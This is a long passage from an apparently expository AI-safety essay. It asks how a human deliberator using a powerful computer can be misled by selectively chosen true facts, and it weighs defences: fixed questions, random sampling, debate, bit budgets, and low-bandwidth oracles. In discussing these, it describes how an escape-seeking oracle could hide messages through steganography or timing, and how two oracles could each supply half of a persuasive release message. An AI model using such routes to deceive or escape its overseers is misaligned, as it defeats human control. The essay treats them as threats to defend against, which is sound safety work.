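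3. A defendant with the result "guilty" is therefore guilty with probability 30/60, or exactly one half. The judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then convicts.
4. A defendant with the result "innocent" is certainly innocent, so she acquits.

She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to maximize convictions. This result doesn't depend on the tie in step 3. If the test wrongly flagged 29 innocent people instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to convict and would still convict 59 people.

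No other test can do better against this judge. She convicts only if her probability of guilt is at least one half, and her probabilities across all results must average to the 30% she started with. If she convicts a fraction *c* of defendants, then *c* × 0.5 can be at most 0.3, so *c* is at most 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if the prosecutor may withhold the result, as long as he can't falsify it and the judge knows which test he ran, because the sceptical reasoning about silence then applies.

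If the judge convicted only when she was at least 99% sure, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most 0.3/0.99, or about 30.3%, of cases, and almost everyone she convicted would be guilty. Similarly, a deliberator who requires very strong evidence before he adopts a conclusion leaves a helper less room to push him into a false one, though he will also miss more true ones.

### Why a rational reader doesn't lose on average

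The prosecutor's test doesn't make the judge's verdicts less accurate overall. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about 30 of the 60 she convicts and all 40 she acquits, 70 in total. A perfect test would have made all 100 verdicts correct, so the prosecutor has denied her that benefit.

This holds for any test whose design she knows. She could always ignore the result and decide as she would have without it, so she changes her verdict only when she expects the change to be at least as good. The guarantee holds only on average, and she still convicts 30 innocent people. It also assumes that reading the result takes no time or effort and that nobody treats her differently because she has read it. The last assumption fails, for example, when someone can blackmail her only if she has read his threat.

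A true report can therefore make this judge less accurate on average only if she is wrong about how someone chose it or reasons badly from it. Suppose she believes that the test flags only 7 of the 70 innocent defendants. She then takes a "guilty" result to mean a 30/37 probability of guilt, about 81%, and convicts. If the test actually flags 60 of them, she convicts 90 people, 30 of them correctly, and correctly acquits the other 10. She is right about 40 defendants, but would have been right about 70 if she had ignored the test. A judge who knew the true figure but didn't do the arithmetic could make the same mistake.

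### Whether this protects a human reader

The guarantee assumes a reader who follows probability theory perfectly. Such a reader would already assign every theorem a probability of 1, so a proof could never change his mind. The deliberator needs proofs because he falls short of this ideal. He can still estimate how likely an unproved theorem is and revise his estimate sensibly, but the guarantee holds only to the extent that he does this well.

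He would also need some idea of what the world might be like and how likely each possibility is. *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post by an economist new to AI alignment, applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI. One objection in the discussion is that, for most questions, it is practically impossible to define the set of possible world states. The judge had only two possibilities to consider, guilty and innocent, but the deliberator couldn't list all the possibilities when thinking about what a good future would be.

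The deliberator can inspect the helper's code, because it runs on his own computer, but if the helper is a simulated person, the code would tell him little about its selection rule. Testing the helper would be more useful. He could have it report on 1,000 other governing programs, including some he knows are bad, and count how often it sends ten favourable theorems about a bad one. This would give him an estimate of the rule, unless the helper can recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

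A copy of the deliberator starts out wanting what he wants, which makes it an appealing helper, but it may want something slightly different after reading a million theorems. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that making two parties' preferences more alike can reduce how much they communicate, so he can't assume that a helper with nearly his own values will tell him nearly everything.

Experiments with language models show how far ordinary readers are from the ideal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 UK adults who discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. In fact-checks, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate,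 but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The falsehoods may have been only a by-product, since telling a model to fabricate evidence didn't significantly increase its effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and that readers could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. When limited to human speed and message length, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage over elite debaters whom the researchers had coached. The test closest to a proof filter is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories,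 about nine in ten of them false. It raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 under ordinary instructions and by 4.6 when told to use only accurate arguments. About 6% of its claims were still plainly false under the second instruction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of true claims, but it suggests that a truth filter weakens a misleading case without eliminating its effect.

These conversations lasted minutes, and when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their 2026 experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is less reassuring for a deliberator whose helper can keep sending him theorems for centuries.

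### Fixing the questions in advance

The deliberator can take the choice away from the helper by writing the questions himself before anyone studies the subject. He might put the same 100 questions to every program that could govern his community and read all the answers. Medicine has a similar rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that major biomedical journals will consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any participants. Registration makes it harder to bury an unwelcome result, but the researchers still choose the trial, just as the prosecutor chose his test. The deliberator should therefore write the list himself instead of approving one the helper drafted.

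The main objection is that he can't ask about what he hasn't thought of, which is why he wanted a helper. He might try to cover unknown subjects by asking whether any further theorem, with a proof of at most a million characters, would reverse his opinion of the program if he studied it for an hour. The computer can settle this by simulation, but the answer will probably be yes even for an excellent program, because some of so many truths will mislead him. He therefore can't learn from a yes whether the theorem would correct his opinion or mislead him.

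### Sampling facts at random

Choosing facts at random prevents anyone from slanting the selection. Suppose a program harms people in 100 of 1,000 possible starting populations. A helper who chooses what to report can easily find ten populations in which the program does no harm. A random sample of ten would also miss all the harmful cases about 35% of the time, but a random sample of 50 would miss them only about 0.5% of the time.

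Random sampling usually misses rare facts, even when they matter most. If the program kills everyone in one case out of 1,000 and is harmless in the rest, a random sample of 50 will miss the disaster 95% of the time, while a helper that wanted to warn him could report it in a single theorem. His computer also has no source of randomness, so he would have to choose the sample using something like the digits of π. Anyone who knew which digits he planned to use could design a program that behaved well in exactly the cases those digits selected.

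Sampling also doesn't determine what to record about each case. In the example with ten theorems, the program altered minds in every case, so choosing populations at random would have been just as misleading if the report still covered only health and contentment. He could instead sample from all true statements about the program, but nearly all of these would be useless details, such as the value of one memory cell at one moment.

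### Opposed reporters

Courts deal with selective evidence by letting the other side speak. A second helper that wanted the deliberator to reject the program would send him the eleventh theorem. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant information. If the decision-maker reasons strategically and is well informed about the subject and what the parties want, one interested party may be enough, because he will be sceptical about anything it leaves out. If he is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally sufficient, but it can make up for these weaknesses when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Any selection of facts that misleads him then harms one of the parties, which has a reason to supply the missing facts.

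For a human deliberator, using a second helper is more promising than relying on his own scepticism, because he doesn't have to imagine the missing fact himself. But the second helper has to know the fact, and the deliberator needs room to read it. The experiments on persuasion suggest that he should also give both sides equal space, because a side that can make three times as many claims may win for that reason alone.

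In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems with a contest of this kind, called *debate*. Two systems take turns arguing about a question, a person judges which was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. In an idealized version, a judge limited to polynomial-time checking can settle any question in PSPACE, because each debater can point the judge to the weakest step in the other's case.

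A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose flaw the honest debater can't find without an enormous amount of computation. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one debater divides a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They showed that the honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer.

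The deliberator's computer already removes this difficulty for formal arguments, since it can check any finite argument for flaws. He would need debaters for questions he can't state formally, such as whether a program governs well, but then whoever convinces him wins. Having a copy of himself judge the debate doesn't help, because the speeches can persuade the copy, as the billboard did.

Costello and colleagues' results give mixed evidence on whether honesty has an advantage with human judges. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them, so the truth had no clear advantage when only one side spoke. But when a second conversation corrected the false claims made for a theory, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This supports hearing from both sides,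 although the correction came last and participants learned that the first AI had misled them. The correction also rebutted definite falsehoods. A debate that admits only proved theorems contains none, so the honest side has to explain why a true statement is misleading.

Even perfectly matched opponents protect him only where their interests conflict. Suppose both helpers come from the same simulated world and want him never to examine it closely. One may sincerely argue for the governing program and the other against it, but neither will send him a theorem about where they came from.

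## How much influence a bounded answer can carry

A hidden message, a slanted choice of theorems or a pair of colluding helpers can influence the deliberator only through the bits he reads. If the number of bits is small enough, he may be fairly safe from these dangers and any that nobody has thought of. A simple counting argument shows how small that number must be, but it depends on an unknown probability.

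### Counting transcripts

If the deliberator reads *k* bits, there are 2^*k* possible transcripts. The people who write the specification can't predict his reaction to every transcript, so from their point of view each has some probability of corrupting him. Let *p* be the average of these probabilities, which is the chance that he would become corrupt if the bits he read came from *k* tosses of a fair coin.

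Now suppose an adversary chooses the transcript and can predict his reaction to every one. The adversary succeeds if at least one of the 2^*k* transcripts would corrupt him. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the *union bound*. Therefore

P(the adversary succeeds) ≤ 2^*k* · *p*.

With *p* = 10^−9, one in a billion, the formula gives these limits:

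| Bits he reads | Possible transcripts | Highest possible chance of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in a thousand |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | no guarantee (the formula gives 1.07) |

A cleverer adversary can't do better, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the deliberator.

The adversary may well achieve less than the bound allows. Suppose a billion people all fit what the designers know about the deliberator, and each is tested on all 1,024 ten-bit transcripts. That makes about a trillion trials, and if *p* is one in a billion, 1,024 of them end in corruption. If each of those involves a different person, an adversary who chooses the transcript could corrupt 1,024 of the billion people, or about one in a million, as in the table. But if all 1,024 involve one unstable person whom any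 transcript would corrupt, choosing the transcript gains the adversary nothing, and the risk stays at one in a billion. So the lack of a guarantee at 30 bits doesn't mean that 30-bit answers are dangerous.

### Whether *p* is small

Ten coin tosses seem unlikely to corrupt the deliberator, but they can mislead him because he takes them for answers and about half are wrong. Suppose he asks whether a governing program is safe and will adopt it if the answer is yes. If the program is unsafe, a coin toss will lead him to adopt it half the time. Then *p* is one half, and the bound gives no guarantee even for a single bit.

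A filter that lets through only correct answers removes this problem and also rules out many transcripts. If only *M* transcripts can occur, the adversary's chance is at most *M* times the average probability for those *M*. But *M* can be huge. The helper that picked ten theorems out of 1,000 could make about 2^78 different selections, so even a one-in-a-billion average gives no guarantee. A small *M* doesn't help either if the question itself selects something harmful. If the deliberator asks for the text that would most convince him, only one transcript is correct, but it may be a very effective trick.

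Measuring *p* is also hard. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a billion, researchers would need about three billion trials without a failure, and they would have to recognise a failure when they saw one. They also couldn't apply results from short transcripts to long ones. If corruption is permanent, *p* cannot shrink as *k* grows, because the first ten of 20 random bits are themselves ten random bits. The bound therefore at least doubles with each extra bit.

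This makes a long deliberation hard to protect. At one bit a day, the guarantee in the table runs out within a month. To keep the adversary's chance at one in a million over 1,000 bits, *p* would have to be below about 10^−307, and no evidence about a human could support such a figure.

Colleagues who share their answers weaken the guarantee in the same way. If three of them each read ten bits and then talk freely, there are 2^30 possible joint transcripts.

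### The same factor in security and statistics

Computer scientists use similar arithmetic to measure how much a program reveals about a secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, considers an adversary who sees a program's output and then has one guess at the secret. The *vulnerability* of a secret *S*, written V(*S*), is the probability of its likeliest value, which is the adversary's best chance without the output. If all values are equally likely and the program uses no randomness, seeing the output *L* raises that chance from 1/|*S*| to

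V(*S* | *L*) = |*L*| / |*S*|,

where |*L*| and |*S*| are the numbers of possible outputs and secrets. An output of *k* bits therefore multiplies the chance by at most 2^*k*. For example, a program that reveals the last five bits of a 32-bit secret raises it from 2^−32 to 2^−27. Smith measures uncertainty by *min-entropy*, which is log₂(1/V), so this program leaks exactly log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

Smith shows that Shannon entropy, which most researchers had used to measure leaks, can mislead because it is an average. For example, suppose one program prints an entire 80-bit secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1, while a second program always prints the last 11 bits. On average the first leaks about 10.2 bits and the second leaks 11, so the first looks slightly safer. But the first gives away the entire secret one time in eight, while an adversary who sees the second's output has only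 one chance in 2^69 of guessing the rest. Measured by min-entropy, the first program leaks about 77 bits. For the same reason, a query budget has to limit every transcript, not just the average one.

Statisticians meet the same factor when they reuse data. An analyst who has seen some results may choose a next test that fits accidents in that particular dataset. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, suppose that for any fixed earlier result, the next analysis goes wrong on a random dataset with probability at most β. If the earlier result in fact came from the same dataset and could take |*Y*| different values, then

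P(the next analysis goes wrong) ≤ |*Y*| · β.

If the earlier results contain *k* bits, |*Y*| is 2^*k*. The proof uses the same union bound, with the unknown dataset replacing the deliberator's unknown reactions. Over several steps, the numbers of possible results multiply, so the bits add.

Dwork and colleagues also define *max-information* as the smallest *k* for which no result makes any dataset more than 2^*k* times as likely as it was before. They warn that *mutual information*, the corresponding average, doesn't give enough protection. Ten bits of max-information can raise a one-in-a-billion risk to about one in a million, while the same amount of mutual information can raise it to about one in six.

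Statisticians can calculate β, but nobody has a comparable theorem about how people react to what they read. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 independent records, each a number between 0 and 1. The chance that their average exceeds the true average by 0.05 or more is at most e^−50, or about 2 in 10^22. Even after the analyst has seen 30 bits of earlier results, the risk is at most about 2 in 10 trillion, and more records would reduce it further.

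### Many questions with few transcripts

A deliberator can sometimes ask many questions and still have few possible transcripts. Smith contrasts guessing a password with searching for a number by halving the range. After *k* halvings there are 2^*k* possible outcomes, but after *k* password guesses there are only *k* + 1, because a correct guess ends the search. Similarly, if the deliberator checks 1,000 candidate programs in a fixed order and stops at the first that passes, there are only 1,001 possible transcripts. He may see up to 1,000 replies, but they give an adversary only about ten bits of choice.

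One of the methods Dwork and colleagues propose for reusing data works on a related principle. If most of an analyst's checks come out as expected, a short description of the exceptions is enough to reconstruct the whole transcript. The deliberator could write down the reply he expects to each of 1,000 questions, and the filter could cut him off after the second surprise. That leaves 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 possible transcripts, or about 19 bits. But this helps only if he already knows most of the answers, and he may have to stop just when he learns he was wrong about something important.

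### What depends on each bit

How much harm an answer can do depends on what the deliberator does with it, not only on how many bits it contains. Suppose he commits in advance to adopting policy A if the answer is yes and policy B if it is no. An adversary who controls the answer can do no more harm than the worse of the two policies. If the deliberator finds both acceptable, it doesn't matter if the adversary chooses between them, but if B would kill everybody, the adversary needs only one bit to do that.

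By the same reasoning, a longer menu is safe at any *k* if every option on it is acceptable. An enemy could choose among 2^30 heating settings for the deliberator's study without harming him, if they all lie between 18 and 22 degrees. The deliberator doesn't need to estimate *p* or know what the enemy wants.

This protection has its own conditions:

- The bits must affect him only through the menu. Thirty bits can spell six letters, so a program should look up the option and apply it without showing him the number.
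- The options must be acceptable in combination with whatever he chooses from other menus. A headache pill and a sleeping pill may each be harmless, but dangerous together.
- He must be right that every option is acceptable. Inspecting 2^30 options at a minute each would take about 2,000 years. A deliberator with unlimited time could do that, but it would be quicker to prove something about all of them at once, as with the temperatures.

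A safe menu also limits how much an answer can help, because even a perfect adviser can improve the deliberator's outcome by at most the difference between the best option and the worst.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this principle to an AI that only answers questions. They call such an AI an oracle, but unlike the deliberator's yes/no oracle, theirs has its own aims. As a worst case, they assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that its overriding goal is to escape, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

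Their *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose from a list *L* that contains no such answer. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no". For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. A list that people have inspected item by item is a safe menu in the sense above. A length limit based on *K* protects much less well, because *K* is as hard to measure as *p*.

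The oracle also needs a reward that favors good answers. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, *L* is a list of companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. With ten companies, the reward can be 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and amounts in between for the others. But people see the answer and may buy the shares, so the oracle could make its prediction come true by announcing it. They consider a question worst when naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely, and best when the right answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

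The reward must also be *episodic*, so that the oracle optimizes only for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. The same can happen with several oracles. Suppose people believe any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could get five bits from each of two oracles. There is no problem if they can check the first half of the answer before asking for the second. But if they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both oracles benefit when people read the message and release them.

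Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask such oracles. He acknowledged that making them safe stops people from asking whatever they like or holding long discussions to clarify what they mean. Even so, one of the winning ideas makes an oracle very useful with only a short list of possible answers. People write down possible criticisms of a plan for building an aligned AI, and the oracle picks one. They spend equal time thinking about its choice and a randomly chosen one, then judge which was more useful. A hostile oracle can waste their time by picking a useless criticism, but it can't add its own text, because people wrote everything on the list.

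One participant in the contest discussion objected to arguments from incentives in general, because training could produce an AI that manipulates even if manipulation wouldn't earn it a higher reward. This is a serious problem for relying on episodic rewards, since a trained AI may have goals that extend beyond the current episode. The objection is much weaker against an inspected list, which limits what the AI can do regardless of its goals.

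### Trying every answer on copies

The deliberator can also avoid estimating *p* by using his unlimited computer. It can run a separate copy of him on each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit transcripts and record what happens to each copy. If no copy goes wrong, the adversary has no harmful transcript to choose. Thirty bits would require about a billion copies, which the computer could also run.

But someone or something must judge whether a copy has become corrupt. If the deliberator reads the copies' conclusions himself, he exposes himself to very long outputs, some from copies that have lost their judgment and may be eager to convince him. A program would need a formal definition of corruption, which nobody has. If another copy judges and reports a single bit, a corrupt copy may persuade it, just as the billboard persuaded the copy sent to inspect possible futures.

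The deliberator could have a program flag copies of himself that reach unusual conclusions, but if 1,023 copies agree and one dissents, the dissenter may be the only one who learned something important. Useful answers are supposed to change his mind, so a test that blocks every change would block the useful ones too.

Even without a definition of corruption, a program can recognise some kinds of damage, such as a copy that never types again or one that asks for unfiltered output. If a test blocks 99 of every 100 corrupting transcripts, the adversary's chance of success falls to at most 2^*k* · *p*/100. Since 100 is more than 2^6, the deliberator can read six more bits without added risk. That is a small gain for such a good test, and the harm to the copies who go wrong also counts against it, if simulated people matter.

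### One bit per use

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced a family of approaches that formally check a powerful AI's outputs before they can affect the world. A *world model* predicts what an output would do, a *safety specification* defines what is acceptable, and a *verifier* checks the output against both. A critic might object that a very intelligent AI could still hide something dangerous in an output that passes, for instance by *steganography* (concealing a message inside innocent-looking data).

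*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a forum post by the paper's co-author Nora Ammann, proposes verifying that a solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit. Canonical answers protected the deliberator in the same way, and both protections fail if the question's one correct answer is a harmful text.

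Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann suggests limiting the entropy of the AI's choice. If this means Shannon entropy, Smith's warning applies. Suppose an AI gives a standard design 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise picks at random from 2^1000 variants. The entropy of its choice is only about one bit, but one time in 1,000 it could send a message of 1,000 bits. A limit on max-information would rule this out.

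In a related forum discussion, a supporter of the approach accepted that a malicious AI might encode messages in irrelevant details of engineering designs. He expected training to reduce this risk to an acceptable level by penalising both complicated designs and biased choices between equally complicated ones. A critic answered that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, and that such penalties might remove helpful surprises along with harmful ones. As an example of a safe and valuable task, the supporter described robots that install solar panels and speak to people only from a highly structured script, which comes close to a safe menu.

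### A lifetime limit of N bits

Ammann recommends the approach for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. Her argument relies on *sound overapproximation*, which means using a model that allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. One critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both sound and informative in this way. Another asked what such a model of human psychology would look like. He also asked how much economically valuable work AI could do if the answer was to use it only where people can verify correctness and uniqueness.

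A commenter suggested a simple model in which attacks of fewer than N bits can't harm a person psychologically. In this model, a long conversation can gradually take control of somebody, but no single phrase can. If each use of the AI conveys at most one bit, each person may use it no more than N times. This claim is stronger than the union bound, which keeps the bound on the risk above zero even for fewer than N bits. N is better treated as the number of bits *k* at which 2^*k* · *p* exceeds the risk people are willing to take. With *p* at one in a billion and an acceptable risk of one in a million, N is about ten.

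The commenter listed several ways the limit could fail. An AI could affect people's minds through their physical surroundings, with drugs or disease for example, so these effects would need separate checks. It could also signal through the time or energy it takes to answer. An intern researching the AI's internal workings could read a message that the AI had left there for people to find. The deliberator's computer uses no energy, but he would face a similar leak if he looked inside a program containing agents.

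The commenter also thought N should depend on the period, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 spread over a year. The number of transcripts is the same, so any benefit from slowness has to come from a smaller *p*. A person with more time can check each answer, sleep on it and forget some of its emotional effect. How much this helps depends on how completely the effects disappear. Suppose the deliberator reads ten bits a year for 1,000 years. If he began every year in exactly the same state, the yearly risks of one in a million would add up to about one in 1,000. If he remembers everything, there are 2^10,000 transcripts and the bound guarantees nothing. He is presumably somewhere in between, since he has to remember something of the answers to learn from them.

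If people could prove that separate AIs can't coordinate acausally, the commenter would allow N bits from each AI instead of N in total. Each AI could then choose only its own few bits, without knowing what the others would send. The proof matters because, in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, each of two oracles would supply half of a dangerous message if it expected the other to supply the rest.

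Nobody knows a good value for N today. The commenter proposed using the first few bits to find higher values that are still safe, or exposing volunteers to longer messages and then killing them or putting them into cryonic storage. Examining the volunteers would show what a message did to them, provided the examiner could avoid picking up the same ideas. Using the first bits to raise the limit is also risky, because a hostile AI that controls the reply to "Would 20 bits be safe?" will say yes whether or not it's true, and then ask for 40. A bit that raises the limit exposes people to everything the later bits could do, so they shouldn't accept it from a source they need the limit to protect them from.

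## What deliberation can still achieve under the restrictions

A deliberator is safest if he reads none of his computer's output, but then the computer is no use to him. Whether the restrictions are worth accepting depends on how much of his work he can do with checked proofs, short answers and single bits.

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The deliberator therefore has to make value judgments as well as factual ones. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the 2012 forum discussion of Christiano's proposal, called this basic philosophical research that nobody yet understands how to do. The deliberator may not have to finish that research, because Christiano wanted the deliberator to be able to encourage the outer AI to replace itself with a different sort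 of agent. Another participant took this to mean that the deliberator needs only a definition good enough to turn the outer AI into one that people can trust with the rest.

The deliberator can also use results without reading them, because results that stay inside the machine don't count against his budget. So he can still do many tasks that look impossible with 30 bits, as long as he can say exactly what he wants.

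### Eight tasks under three filters

The table assumes that the proof filter shows only statements and verdicts, that a short answer has at most 30 bits, and that the total number of yes/no answers has a small lifetime limit.

| Task | Checked proof | Short answer | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem he has stated | Yes | Yes, though one bit is enough | Yes |
| Finding a program that meets a specification | Yes, and he can use it unread | He can use it unread | He can use it unread |
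| Optimizing a formal objective | Yes, with proof that nothing scores higher | Yes, as a number from his own list | Whether any option beats a given score |
| Reading one number from a simulation | Yes, but the proof adds little | Yes | Yes, one binary digit at a time |
| Testing a moral argument | The logic but not the premises | A copy's opinion | A copy's opinion |
| Forming new concepts | Only tests of concepts he supplies | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
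| Creating helpers | They can send him only theorems | They can send a few words | They can vote |
| Inspecting possible futures | Facts he can define | A few measurements | One fact at a time |

Theorems are the easiest case, because a single bit tells him what he wants to know.

Programs are almost as easy. Suppose the deliberator wants a program that finds the shortest route through any maze. He asks whether some program of at most 10,000 characters has a proof, of at most a million characters, that it does this. If the answer is yes, his next program can find the alphabetically first such program and run it on his maze. He then reads the route, or only the first turn if the route is too long.

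Filtering what the deliberator sees doesn't remove the risk of using programs he hasn't read, because the filter doesn't check what he submits. If his final definition of the goal includes "the first program that meets specification S", the outer AI's goal will depend on that program. A gap in S could then ruin the result even if nothing misleading ever reached him.

Optimization works best when the deliberator supplies the options. He could list 1,000 rules for dividing work among his copies, define a score such as total idle hours, and read the number of the winning rule, which takes ten bits. The winning rule is best only by the score he defined, as with Armstrong's marketing worlds.

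Reading a number from a simulation also takes few bits. If he simulates a village of 500 people for a century, nine bits are enough to give the number still alive. The hard part is defining "alive". If he built the village from copies of H, the program can find each copy in memory and count the ones still running. If he simulated it atom by atom, he would first have to define a living person in terms of atoms.

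He can inspect possible futures in the same way, one measurement at a time, but he learns nothing about what he didn't think to measure. Simulating worlds full of suffering is also a moral problem, because their inhabitants suffer even if the filter keeps him from seeing them. A participant in the 2012 discussion pointed out that a decent person with infinite computing power would not want to create or observe such worlds, and so would not look for Earth by simulating every possible world.

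He can easily create helpers by running more copies of H, but talking to them is difficult. An hour's conversation runs to about 9,000 words, which is tens of thousands of bits even on a low estimate of the information per word. He could let the copies talk among themselves and send him a vote, but a copy that picks up a corrupting idea can persuade the others before they vote.

### How far he can make a moral question formal

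A moral argument has a part that a machine can check. Suppose the deliberator holds three beliefs:

- Adding people whose lives are worth living never makes a world worse.
- If two worlds contain the same people, and in one of them everybody is equally happy and the total happiness is higher, that world is better.
- If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A.

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed what beliefs like these imply. World A has 100 people at a happiness level of 10. Adding 100 people at level 2 gives A+, which is no worse. Making all 200 people equally happy at level 7 then gives B. The total rises from 1,200 to 1,400, so B is better than A+ and therefore better than A. After 13 rounds in the same proportions, the best world has 819,200 people at a level of about 0.1.

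If he also believes that 100 excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living, his beliefs contradict one another. A proof checker can establish this and report it in one bit. He might have noticed this contradiction himself, but if he held 50 principles, he would probably miss some contradictions. The result doesn't show which belief he should give up, because all four are premises and any three of them may be consistent.

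To go further, he needs a formal version of a word such as "better". He could define it directly, perhaps as "having more total happiness", with happiness defined as some measurable state of H. The computer could then rank worlds perfectly, but he would already have settled the moral dispute by choosing that definition.

Or he could define it through a judge, by asking "Would a copy of H, after 1,000 hours with this argument, press 1 for 'sound'?" This question is formally stated, and the computer can answer it correctly. He can do the same with any question that a copy can think about. The answer is a fact about the copy, and is a good guide to ethics only if the copy's judgment is good and the argument hasn't corrupted it.

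The deliberator can test a verdict by varying the conditions under which his copies reach it. Suppose he runs 1,000 copies, some tired and some rested, some alone and some in company, with the premises in different orders, and reads how many pressed 1. A result of 520 would suggest that the verdict depends on things that shouldn't matter. A result of 1,000 is more encouraging, but all the copies have the same brain, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them.

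New concepts are even harder to obtain. Before Turing, nobody had an exact definition of what a machine can compute, and an oracle that answered only formally stated questions couldn't have supplied one. A mathematician could have asked for the shortest definition that satisfies ten requirements, but would first have had to choose those requirements, which is most of the work of defining a concept.

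### The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based an argument against restricted oracles on this difficulty. He wrote it as a dialogue in which Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions and Bob raises objections.

Alice starts from the reasonable position that an AI that only answers questions is strictly safer than one that can act freely. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* agrees, but adds that people remain vulnerable to traps, social engineering and growing dependence on the AI. Bob replies that safety has to be weighed against usefulness. An AI that can build its own technology might protect the world from the next dangerous AI. An AI that only answers questions could do the same only if people asked it something just as dangerous, such as how to build the other kind of AI.

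Alice then puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon and allows it only a few bits at fixed times, to say which of two policies would better protect the world. Bob answers that a hostile AI could pick the policy that leads to a future hostile AI, even without communicating with it. So Alice lets the AI only prove theorems that people chose beforehand, using the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier checks the proof, prints 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite.

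Bob accepts that this might be safe. This is the first premise of the argument, and he states it cautiously.

Bob's second premise is that the device is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that researchers at MIRI almost never know exactly which theorem they want, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. If they had owned the device from the start, he says, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would be only a week or a month ahead.

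Alice's remedy is to let the AI suggest theorems, such as by outlining a *tiling agent*, roughly an agent that can safely build successors like itself. Bob's third premise is that this gives the AI a rich channel again. Its outline for a new AI could contain a decision-theory trap that nobody has thought of, even though the accompanying proof would be valid.

The essay on boxed AI that introduced the NP-Oracle and the IP-Oracle disputes the second premise. Because repeated yes/no questions can extract a whole design, the oracle is useful for anything people can specify. The essay grades the possibilities by whether they would be *pivotal*, meaning that they could prevent a catastrophe from hostile AI:

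- Software and hardware built to a specification look clearly possible but probably not pivotal.
- Better components for AI systems are probably possible but not pivotal.
- Molecular machines would be pivotal, but people may not be able to specify them.
- AI systems that people can understand might be pivotal. The oracle would search a space of programs that are easy to interpret, instead of neural networks, for the one that performs best. Someone would first have to define that space.

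This reply works well when most of the specification comes from the laws of physics or the rules of a programming language. It is weaker for MIRI's problem, because a researcher can't write a specification before he can say which theorem he wants.

### A deliberator without a deadline

Bob measures usefulness in weeks because he thinks somebody will soon build a dangerous AI. The deliberator has no rivals, and no time passes in the real world while he thinks, because his centuries are steps in a mathematical definition. When Christiano announced the proposal, he presented this as its attraction, saying that people under threat of catastrophe could leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

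A gain of one week is therefore no objection here. If the deliberator needs 300 years to think of the right theorem, he can take that long, and a one-bit answer confirming it is still useful. But having that much time also makes the checker less valuable, because he could find many proofs himself. The checker matters mainly for proofs that are too long for any human.

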